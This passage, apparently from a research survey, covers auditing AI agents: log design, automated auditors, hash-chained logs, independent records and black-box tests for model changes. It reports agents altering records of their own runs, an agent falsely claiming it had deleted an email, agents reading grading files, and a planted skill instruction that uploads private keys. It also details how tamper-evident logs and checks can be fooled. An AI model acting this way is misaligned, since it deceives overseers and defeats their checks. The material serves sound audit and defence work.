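| Output | The model's output before any processing | An altered harness rewrites the answer |
| Output | Destination | A copy goes to an additional recipient |

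To rerun a step, an examiner needs the sampling settings, which control how the model picks among likely next words. Many hosted models won't repeat an answer exactly even with identical settings. Every entry also needs a time and a correlation identifier, which is a reference number that the agent's log shares with other logs. An examiner can use these to match, for example, an email in the agent's log to the same email on the mail server.

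Storing a hash instead of the returned content saves space and keeps customer data out of the log, but the operator should keep the full text of anything that may disappear, such as a web page.

A record with all sixteen fields can still fail to reveal a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper given everything in the agent's context but break a rule because of a fact outside it. For example, an agent might send a salary file to a colleague who moved last week to a team that isn't allowed to see it. To find that violation, the examiner needs the company's record of who held which role on the day the file was sent.

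Such a detailed record is also a risk to the people it describes. Chan and colleagues note that agent logs may count as personal data, and that some providers offered business customers services without logging. One such service from Google still kept logs for 72 hours, so an investigator who started a week after an incident would have found no logs there. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, selective recording and hashed summaries, but say they haven't established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

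### One claim in five states of evidence

Operators tend to make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records (which must be obtainable and have named writers), and the rule for reaching a verdict. The email claim specifies none of these.

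Zhao rewrites the claim for an imaginary firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao made up the records for teaching and ran no agent. The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy named P-7. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent.

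The evidence comes from three logs. The agent writes one, the authorisation server records grants in another, and the mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, records deliveries in the third. One proven violation contradicts the claim that every email in scope complied. To support the claim, the records must establish that no email in scope is missing and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

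Suppose first that the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address and that an approval step exists. It doesn't show any emails the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

All three logs are then available for one email. The agent's log lists a grant, and the server's log shows that a person approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email complied, but supporting the claim about March still requires the same match for every other delivery.

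Another email went to a press address. The agent's log records a confirmation from its chat interface, under a user's account, but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering it. The email therefore violated P-7 and contradicts the claim about the whole month.

For another email, the agent's log contains neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The lost log may have contained a grant, so the verdict is undecidable rather than a violation. The auditor should report the loss of the log separately as a record-keeping failure.

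In the last state, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The signatures cover only the entries that exist, so another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, is needed to show who sent the fourth email.

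The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation for the press email, so someone who had altered the harness could have produced the same entry without any click. Many operators would still have counted it as an approval. A grant, by contrast, comes from a server that the agent can't write to. It names the recipient and the attachment, and because it exists before the email leaves, the gateway could check it before delivery. AIMS, a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, states that interface confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Yet the draft's minimum list of log fields includes the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient, so a log that met only this minimum could not settle Zhao's claim.

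The verdict depends on the wording of P-7. If the firm's policy had accepted a click in the chat window as approval, sending the press email might have complied. The verdict also doesn't show whether the cause was a planted instruction, a disloyal employee or an honest mistake, and even a valid grant doesn't show what the approver understood.

### What good records cost, and what survives without them

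To see how far existing agents are from this standard, Nian and colleagues ran their own scanner on the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that a project that doesn't check what reaches its tools is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because the findings don't measure the quality of the projects' logs. Some of the 617 may also be false alarms. The scanner placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier, and when they ran a later version on another project, OpenClaw, automatic triage classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

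More direct evidence on delay comes from Aegis, another of the group's systems, which sits between the model and its tools. It inspects each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed log. Across 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay does not justify keeping a less detailed log.

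Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent making 20 calls per run would have at least one false alarm in about a fifth of its runs. Aegis records only the immediate caller and the session, so it can't trace a request that passed through several agents.

Nian and colleagues also examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, uses secret keys to slightly change each agent's word probabilities. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent, though competing methods reached at most about 4 per cent.

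This only partly replaces a log. It can't restore the arguments of a tool call, check a policy or show that anyone altered a record. It also works only if the operator built in the signal and kept the keys before the incident, so it is itself a kind of record-keeping. All three pieces of evidence depend on the group's own tools, and nobody in the study fully audited a deployed agent.

### How well automated auditors find violations

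People can't read every log, so operators hand much of the work to language models. How well the models do depends heavily on which part of the record they see. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's final reply may not show whether the agent changed a booking before or after the customer confirmed.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured the effect on a simulated customer-support desk, using 100 clean runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the clean version. One such fault was a refund issued without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on their type. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

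When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Part of the improvement came from the instruction, since the model did worse when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply. However, it caught only 9 of 50 replies to which Mohammadi had added an invented promise. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters was useless as a detector because it flagged all 100 clean runs.

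The simulated faults were clear-cut, and results on more realistic runs are worse. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, replayed 149 recorded runs of agents doing office work, 81 of them harmful. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every action, it flagged 81.5 per cent of the harmful runs and 11.8 per cent of the safe ones. Using simple rules to choose which actions the model examined took 69 per cent fewer tokens, and the model flagged 72.8 per cent of the harmful runs and 5.9 per cent of the safe ones.

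These detection rates are somewhat inflated. The model provider's safety filter blocked some of the logs, and Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each blocked log as a detection. Without these, the rates could fall to 64.2 per cent for the full check and 55.6 per cent for the cheaper one. They also kept only runs on which two separate labels agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The false-alarm rate also varied, reaching 24.2 per cent for the cheaper method on another set of runs. If one run in a thousand were harmful, even a false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent would give an operator about 80 false alarms for every real detection.

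In the study, the logs recorded browser clicks by the number of the page element but had no field for the text on the button. Without that text, the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked, and in two harmful runs they skipped the click that had triggered an alarm in the full check.

Stronger models don't remove the problem. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, reviewed 30 runs from a benchmark called ClawsBench. The committee found one of the five violations that two human reviewers had identified, and the published agreement figures imply that it also raised two false alarms. The sample is small, and the human reviewers initially disagreed about three runs before settling on a common answer.

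Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a model judge reviewed 855 cases involving agents with memory. It caught 61 of 62 confidentiality violations but raised 95 false alarms, some of them based on hallucinated leaks. It caught 55 of 64 authorisation violations, with 26 false alarms. A single accuracy figure for an auditor can hide such differences between types of violation.

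Sometimes a judge records a problem but the operator never learns of it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to study the quality checks on their company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate reported none. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the order or its confirmation, and the judge had filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The judge's scores had no effect on the gate, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests.

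A poor result may therefore come from the record, the judge or how the operator uses the judge's findings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *CatchBench* that a low score alone can't show whether the record was too thin or the method too weak. In their tests on finished runs, the best method for telling failures from successes scored 0.85 on programming tasks and 0.67 on customer-service tasks, where guessing scores about 0.5. The best method for finding the step that caused a failure was right in 45 per cent of 126 runs. These were ordinary failures, and nothing in the results suggests tampering would be easier to locate.

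Reviewers can judge a transcript more reliably when they have context about the task. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described in late 2025 how it searches the transcripts of its own model tests for cheating. It began with reviewer models deliberately set to flag too much, had people check what they flagged, and refined the reviewers' instructions accordingly. It still combines the scores of several models to reduce the effect of individual errors. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task, and false alarms also fell after it rewrote vague rules in the instructions to the agents under test.

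## Whether the record can be believed

The researchers who tested automated auditors assumed the log was accurate and measured how well a model could read it. An examiner who suspects tampering also has to consider whether the log is true, since an altered harness can write a false one. Agents are also a risk. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators of a 2026 incident found agents trying to alter the records of their own runs.

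A believable record needs integrity, meaning that the entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, and completeness, meaning that every relevant event is there. Cryptography protects integrity well but does very little for completeness. People who sell or buy "tamper-proof logs" easily confuse the two.

### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes the hash of each entry depend on all the entries before it. For entry number i, the logging program computes

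h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Here is an invented log of the accounts department's agent:

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 118 | h_1 = H(h_0, entry 1) |
| 2 | Looked up the supplier's address | h_2 = H(h_1, entry 2) |
| 3 | Sent the customer list to an outside address | h_3 = H(h_2, entry 3) |
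| 4 | Sent a summary to the finance manager | h_4 = H(h_3, entry 4) |

Suppose an intruder edits entry 3 so that the customer list seems to have gone to a colleague. An examiner who recomputes h_3 from the new text gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the intruder has replaced h_3 as well, the mismatch appears at h_4, because the stored h_4 was computed from the old h_3.

The intruder can also replace h_4. The four hashes then match the four entries, and nothing in the file shows the edit. Recomputing the chain takes a tiny fraction of a second and requires no secret, since anyone can compute H. Signing the entries helps only if the intruder can't use the signing key, and a harness that signs its own log has that key, so an intruder who controls the harness can use it too.

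An outside auditor who received h_4 before the edit can still detect the rewrite if the intruder can't reach the auditor's copy, because the chain now ends in a different value. The mismatch proves that somebody changed the log but doesn't show which entry. If the last value the auditor received was h_2, the intruder can rewrite entries 3 and 4 without the auditor noticing, so the auditor has to receive new hashes often.

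Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source logging package, describes an outside witness that stores the log's latest hash and its number of entries. With that number, an auditor knows which position to compare once the log has grown. The number also makes it obvious when someone has deleted a day's entries and recomputed the rest. The witness proves nothing to the customers of the agent's vendor if the vendor runs it.

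Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested several kinds of tampering at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry could reveal the change. The simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes, which made the tampering easier to detect. If the attacker had recomputed them, the chain alone would have detected nothing.

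They also tested forks, where an operator keeps two logs that begin identically and then differ, and shows each to a different auditor. Each log is a valid chain by itself, so checking the chain alone detected none of the ten forks. Comparing the logs with externally published hashes detected all ten.

### From captured machines to dishonest loggers

These methods are much older than AI agents. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log designed to stop an attacker who captures the machine from reading earlier entries or changing them unnoticed. The machine derives a new secret key after each entry and erases the old one. The attacker finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier ones from it. The design doesn't protect entries written after the capture.

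Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the party keeping the log might be dishonest. Other parties submit events, and auditors keep challenging the logger to prove that a particular event is still there and that the current log extends the one they saw before. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so that a proof needs only about twenty of them for a log of a million entries. They measured more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits per second, which showed that constant checking was practical.

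Their design relies on the parties who submit events to report them honestly. With an AI agent, the harness usually both reports the events and keeps the log, so relying on the reporter's honesty no longer protects anyone.

### Why an intact log can't prove compliance

Zhao gives a short proof that an agent's own log, however well sealed, is not enough to show that the agent followed a rule. An example is the claim that every external email in March had a valid grant, the kind of permission described in the previous section, considered under two possible versions of March.

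In one version, the agent sends emails a and b, each with a grant. In the other, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The signed log is identical in both versions, but the claim is true only in the first. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict both times. "Supported" would be wrong if c was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so only "undecidable" is never wrong. Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

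More generally, suppose that, whatever really happened, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported". If the claim is false, supporting it would be an error. If it is true, another possible history has the same records and one extra, unlogged violation, so the argument about email c applies again.

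Hash chains, signatures and an outside party that holds the latest hash don't affect this argument, because they protect only the entries that the agent's side submitted, and c was not one of them. The outside party can catch the deletion of an entry after the last checkpoint, but it can't catch an entry that nobody wrote. Likewise, if only the agent's side records approvals, the records could be identical even if no person approved anything.

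The claim is easier to disprove. If the mail gateway shows that the agent sent c, and a complete list of grants has none for c, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.

The proof treats the agent and its team as a single audited party, which keeps its own log and can add signatures to it. It assumes that this party can leave actions out of the log but never adds invented ones. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. Finally, it assumes that any approval the writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

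The assumption that agents never invent log entries is clearly too generous. Dropping it makes more histories consistent with the log, so a log that could not support the claim before still can't. The assumption matters more when the log is used to contradict a claim, because without it, an entry in the agent's own log no longer proves that the action took place.

The claim would hold if the extra violation were impossible to hide, for instance because email could leave the company only through the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the program that carries the tool calls, so that an outsider can check that it is the published version and records everything it handles. They haven't built this, and they concede that an agent might still act through a channel outside the attested part.

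### How well readers spot a false log

Zhao's result would matter less if real logs were mostly accurate, or if a careful reader could usually tell when they weren't. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Hearsay*, a September preprint.

Dai and colleagues first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had append-only logs that the framework itself wrote. A language model read the code and had to cite the file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified, but no person checked these sixteen verdicts. Two people did check 33 of the model's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, one fewer than the threshold set in advance, and the paper makes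 no claims about those properties.

They then added a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and made the harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as designed, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

The logs of SWE-agent, another coding harness, can mislead even when nobody has altered them. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with an independent record and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.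 The omissions come from a flaw in the software, but an examiner who sees only the log can't notice them, let alone tell whether they were deliberate.

The test of readers used logs from five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Three models read the logs, along with the output of the failing test and the final code changes, and correctly named the fault the agent had worked on 74 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the final code.

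The models were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. Each model had to quote its evidence and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words backed it up. Sonnet 5 overstated the share of its quotations with such backing by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 46 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 55. Between 4 and 15 per cent of the quotations did not occur in the material. The standard for backing was also lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

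Dai and colleagues next made one change in a copy of each of 115 logs. They removed a piece, rewrote one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) or added something that never happened. They kept revising their method until a strong model that saw the original and the copy side by side could pick out the copy no better than chance. Readers saw one log at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it.

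| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected far more of the altered logs than the other models did, but it also wrongly flagged about two in five unaltered logs. Larger changes were no easier to detect. Sonnet 5's detection rate stayed between 44 and 53 per cent from the smallest quarter of changes to the largest.

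Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether the aider logs were faithful, Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek did worse than chance, rejecting 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models did better with invented sentences, which Sonnet 5 flagged in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

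### Comparing the log with an independent record

The alternative is to record the run a second time from outside the harness. Dai and colleagues logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed, in a store that the harness could not write to. A program then compared this independent record with the harness's log. An entry found only in the independent record was omitted from the harness's log, while one found only in the harness's log was invented or rewritten.

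The comparison needs a few rules for each log format, 15 to 26 lines of code, to divide the log into pieces. It also needs exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message to the model. The results depend on when the researchers fixed these rules.

| Runs | Altered logs reported | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
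| Held-out runs, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs of the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate on the held-out runs was 32 per cent, or about 1 per cent after a later change to the check. Most of the 37 flagged logs had the same harmless cause. A run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the recorded messages. Dai and colleagues had exempted this output in one log format, but extended the exemption to two more only after reading these logs. The lower figure is therefore too optimistic to use as a forecast.

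The runs with GPT-5.5 are much better evidence, because Dai and colleagues had committed the rules and exemptions before the first log existed. The program reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean logs, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls, so they don't count as false alarms. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is still compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. The rules were also strict enough to catch mismatched records, because the program raised an alarm for all 199 clean logs when it compared each one with the independent record of a different run.

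Exemptions also give an attacker a place to insert false text. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the independent record, and asked it to add one undetected invention to each of 50 logs. Over two rounds, the model failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because the original check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A one-line change that let each recorded piece account for only one log entry stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from another harness, cline, that the original check had passed.

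A harness can also falsify a result before it reaches either the model or the log, for example by changing "test failed" to "test passed". The operating system still provides the test's exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. The program compared exit codes with the log and reported the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to hide. It raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

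The method assumes that whoever runs the independent record is honest. It can't check prompts that the harness writes itself, and for a final tool output it has only an exit code, not the content. The tests covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, under a single operator. An agent that works for days in someone's mailbox might leave messier records. A match also shows only that the log is faithful. If a planted instruction hijacks the agent and the harness logs everything accurately, the two records will still match.

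Giving models the independent record to read didn't help much. On the main runs, it changed the rate at which the three models named the fault by two points or less. Dai and colleagues did not ask the models to use the independent record to look for alterations, so it is unclear whether a model could replace their comparison program.

### What the agent reports and what the system did

A harness that logs accurately will still record an agent's false statement. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate agents that had email accounts and could run commands. One researcher pressed an agent called Ash to delete an email. Ash had no tool for that, so it reset the email program on its own machine and reported the problem solved. The email was still on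 the provider's server, and Ash had deleted only its own access to it.

In several other cases in the study, agents' reports also differed from the actual state of the system. A hash chain would have preserved Ash's report intact, but somebody still had to check the mailbox to find out that the report was false.

The log of a tool call can also be accurate but leave out nearly everything that mattered. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks citations using a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts. An attacker has added an instruction to run one more script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the expected check. The agent's log records this only as a single command that finished successfully.

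AgentSpy, published in October, records activity one level lower. A program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. AgentSpy logs these requests, known as system calls, for the agent and every program it starts. In the example, the log shows a program opening the private key and then contacting an unknown server. The agent runs inside an isolated virtual machine and does not contribute to the log.

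Bühler and colleagues tested five attacks hidden in scripts, running each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. Fixed rules, such as an alert whenever a program reads a private key, detected 14 of the 18 and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, in which the script added an outside address to a project's settings so that someone could later send the code there. The agent was allowed to change files in that folder, and no rule covered new addresses. The study used only one example of each kind of attack and one harness, so it can't establish a general detection rate, but it does show that detecting an attack requires a rule about what to look for, even when the independent record is good.

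The same kind of record can reveal misconduct even when the result is correct. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three attempts. In 6 of them, the agent had read the files used to grade it, and in 2 it had run the supplied solution instead of working out the answer.

They report no significant slowdown from the monitoring, but the test was too weak to rule one out. For each task, they compared ten runs with monitoring to ten without, and running times varied a lot. In one comparison the median was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, and even that difference was not statistically significant. They calculated that detecting differences of the sizes they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

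### Where to keep the independent record

An operator can put the independent record in several places, and each gives a view of different events.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every prompt and every reply | What the harness did with a reply; tool output that never went back to the model |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Each tool call that passes through, with its arguments | Actions through tools that bypass the gateway |
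| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, servers contacted | The text of encrypted messages; events on other machines |
| Affected service, such as a mail server | What actually arrived or changed there | Why the agent acted; what it did elsewhere |

The model provider may already have its own copy of the model calls, and the operator can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their runs with GPT-5.5, and each matched their own byte for byte. They checked only one provider, and an operator would need to request the copies before the provider deletes them.

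A gateway can stop an action as well as record it, but only if the agent has to use it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway on a separate machine to which the agent had no credentials and tested it with two agent harnesses. When the harnesses' built-in tools for commands, files and the web were left on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. The gateway's log would have had no entry for the action, and an auditor might have concluded that nothing had happened. Installing the gateway therefore includes switching off the overlapping tools. The log also needs an outside checkpoint, because an administrator could otherwise rewrite the whole database.

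The operating system gives the most detailed view of what happens on the agent's own machine and is the best place to find out whether a script read a private key. It is less useful when most of the work happens on somebody else's servers, as when an agent manages a calendar or a customer database over the internet. In that case, the examiner may see little more than a series of encrypted connections to the same address.

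Only the affected service records the effect of an agent's action. That service often belongs to a different organisation with no reason to protect the agent's operator, so its records are more believable but harder to get. For the claim about external emails, the mail gateway's list is probably the best single record, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had read files it shouldn't have.

### Cost, privacy and collusion

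The full system of hashes adds little time or storage per entry. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, it took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. They published one combined hash for every 100 entries on a low-cost blockchain network and estimated the price at $2.30 per 100,000 entries, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits, and a blockchain useful when two organisations are in a dispute and have never agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes.

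Kodathala's gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Dai and colleagues' independent record needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their entire log at every step. These figures exclude the staff needed to run the second system and investigate its alarms, which may well be the larger expense.

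Privacy is a harder problem, because a full independent record puts a copy of every customer's data in another organisation's hands. Brömme recommends keeping the raw transcripts inside the company and giving the outside party only hashes. This protects integrity with almost no loss of privacy. But if someone replaces a message with a harmless substitute before it is hashed, the outside party will hold a valid hash of the substitute. If the outside party observes the messages itself and stores only their hashes, it can show that a message is missing from the agent's log, but not what the message contained.

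Zhao suggests that the independent writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the email claim, these would include the recipient, the time and the hash of the attachment, but not the text of the email. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those entries. However, all the keys for a batch come from one batch key, and a court that forced the company to hand over the batch key could read the whole batch.

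The independent record is of little use if the people who keep it work with the people it is supposed to check. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. An operator who runs both the harness and the independent record can falsify both. The provider's copy would still expose changes to the messages, unless the provider took part too. Records held by several organisations with opposed interests are harder to falsify together, although none of these studies measured how much harder.

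*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) examines how insiders can misuse a record without falsifying it. In the paper's system, every message between agents carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. A malicious insider can program an agent to send a harmful command whenever a routine message from an innocent agent arrives, and to cite that message as the reason. All the signatures are valid, and rerunning the events without the innocent message makes the harm disappear, so that message looks like the cause.

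The system separates causal involvement from fault. An innocent agent can count as involved, but the system finds an agent at fault only if the agent's own signed messages broke a duty registered beforehand. This guarantee assumes that nobody steals a signing key, that the components can be rerun exactly, and that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. An auditor with only the record can't see instructions that insiders passed outside it.

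## What can be detected from inputs and outputs alone

Keeping an independent record takes cooperation from the operator, the model provider or the owner of the mail server. A customer who rents an agent over the internet may get none. With only black-box access, they have to look for signs of tampering in the agent's replies.

### Testing new answers against old ones

A single odd answer is weak evidence of tampering, because a language model picks each token at random from the likely ones, so even an unaltered model can word its replies differently each time. An examiner can instead record a behavioural baseline by collecting many answers to each of a fixed set of prompts while the agent is known to be sound. Later, the examiner sends the same prompts again and uses a two-sample test to check whether the new answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

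Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for models behind an API. It works like this:

1. The examiner picks the prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
2. The examiner collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the API, or 250 on each side.
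3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts over pairs within the reference set (A), pairs within the new set (B) and pairs that take one answer from each (C). It then computes D = A + B − 2C.
5. To see how large D gets by chance, the program shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two sets and recomputes D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled values reach the real one, the examiner concludes that something has changed.

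Suppose two old answers agree at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at 15. Then D = 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. But D can also be zero for two different models if they differ in ways that matching positions don't capture.

The 5 per cent threshold sets the false-alarm rate. The test's median power, the share of real changes it detects, was 77.4 per cent against models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (made to produce text with a hidden statistical signal). Its power was much lower against the mildest change, which stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The test detected every swap for a different model, except between some pairs within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of swaps.

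The test also detected retraining more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An intruder who retrains a model to add one bad behavior may therefore also change its answers to unrelated questions.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 whose outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test can't show why the outputs differed. Together AI was one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded the company.

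### Where the test fails

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the same test against providers who want to avoid detection. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit quantisation stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, the rate expected from false alarms alone. That is far worse than Gao and colleagues found for similar changes, so the test's power probably depends a lot on the model and the quantisation method. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5 per cent when the simulated provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised copy.

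Other methods that use only text did no better on quantised models. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the quantised models' answers from those of the originals, and accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Asking a model to identify itself also fails, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name. An examiner can't rely on switching off the randomness and checking for identical text either. Over 100 prompts, the outputs of API services and a local copy never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

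A provider who recognises a fixed set of test prompts can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The examiner therefore has to keep the prompts secret and, ideally, make them look like ordinary traffic.

### Cheaper tests and smaller changes

Testing 25 prompts ten times every hour gets expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer queries. It relies on finding "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

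To find border inputs, the examiner sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. The examiner then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and three answers to each in a later check. Three answers to a single prompt are weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unaltered model will produce the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. The method therefore averages over the five prompts.

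This method scored 0.9 on a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to nine open models. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61, and reaching 0.88 with it would cost $67 a year.

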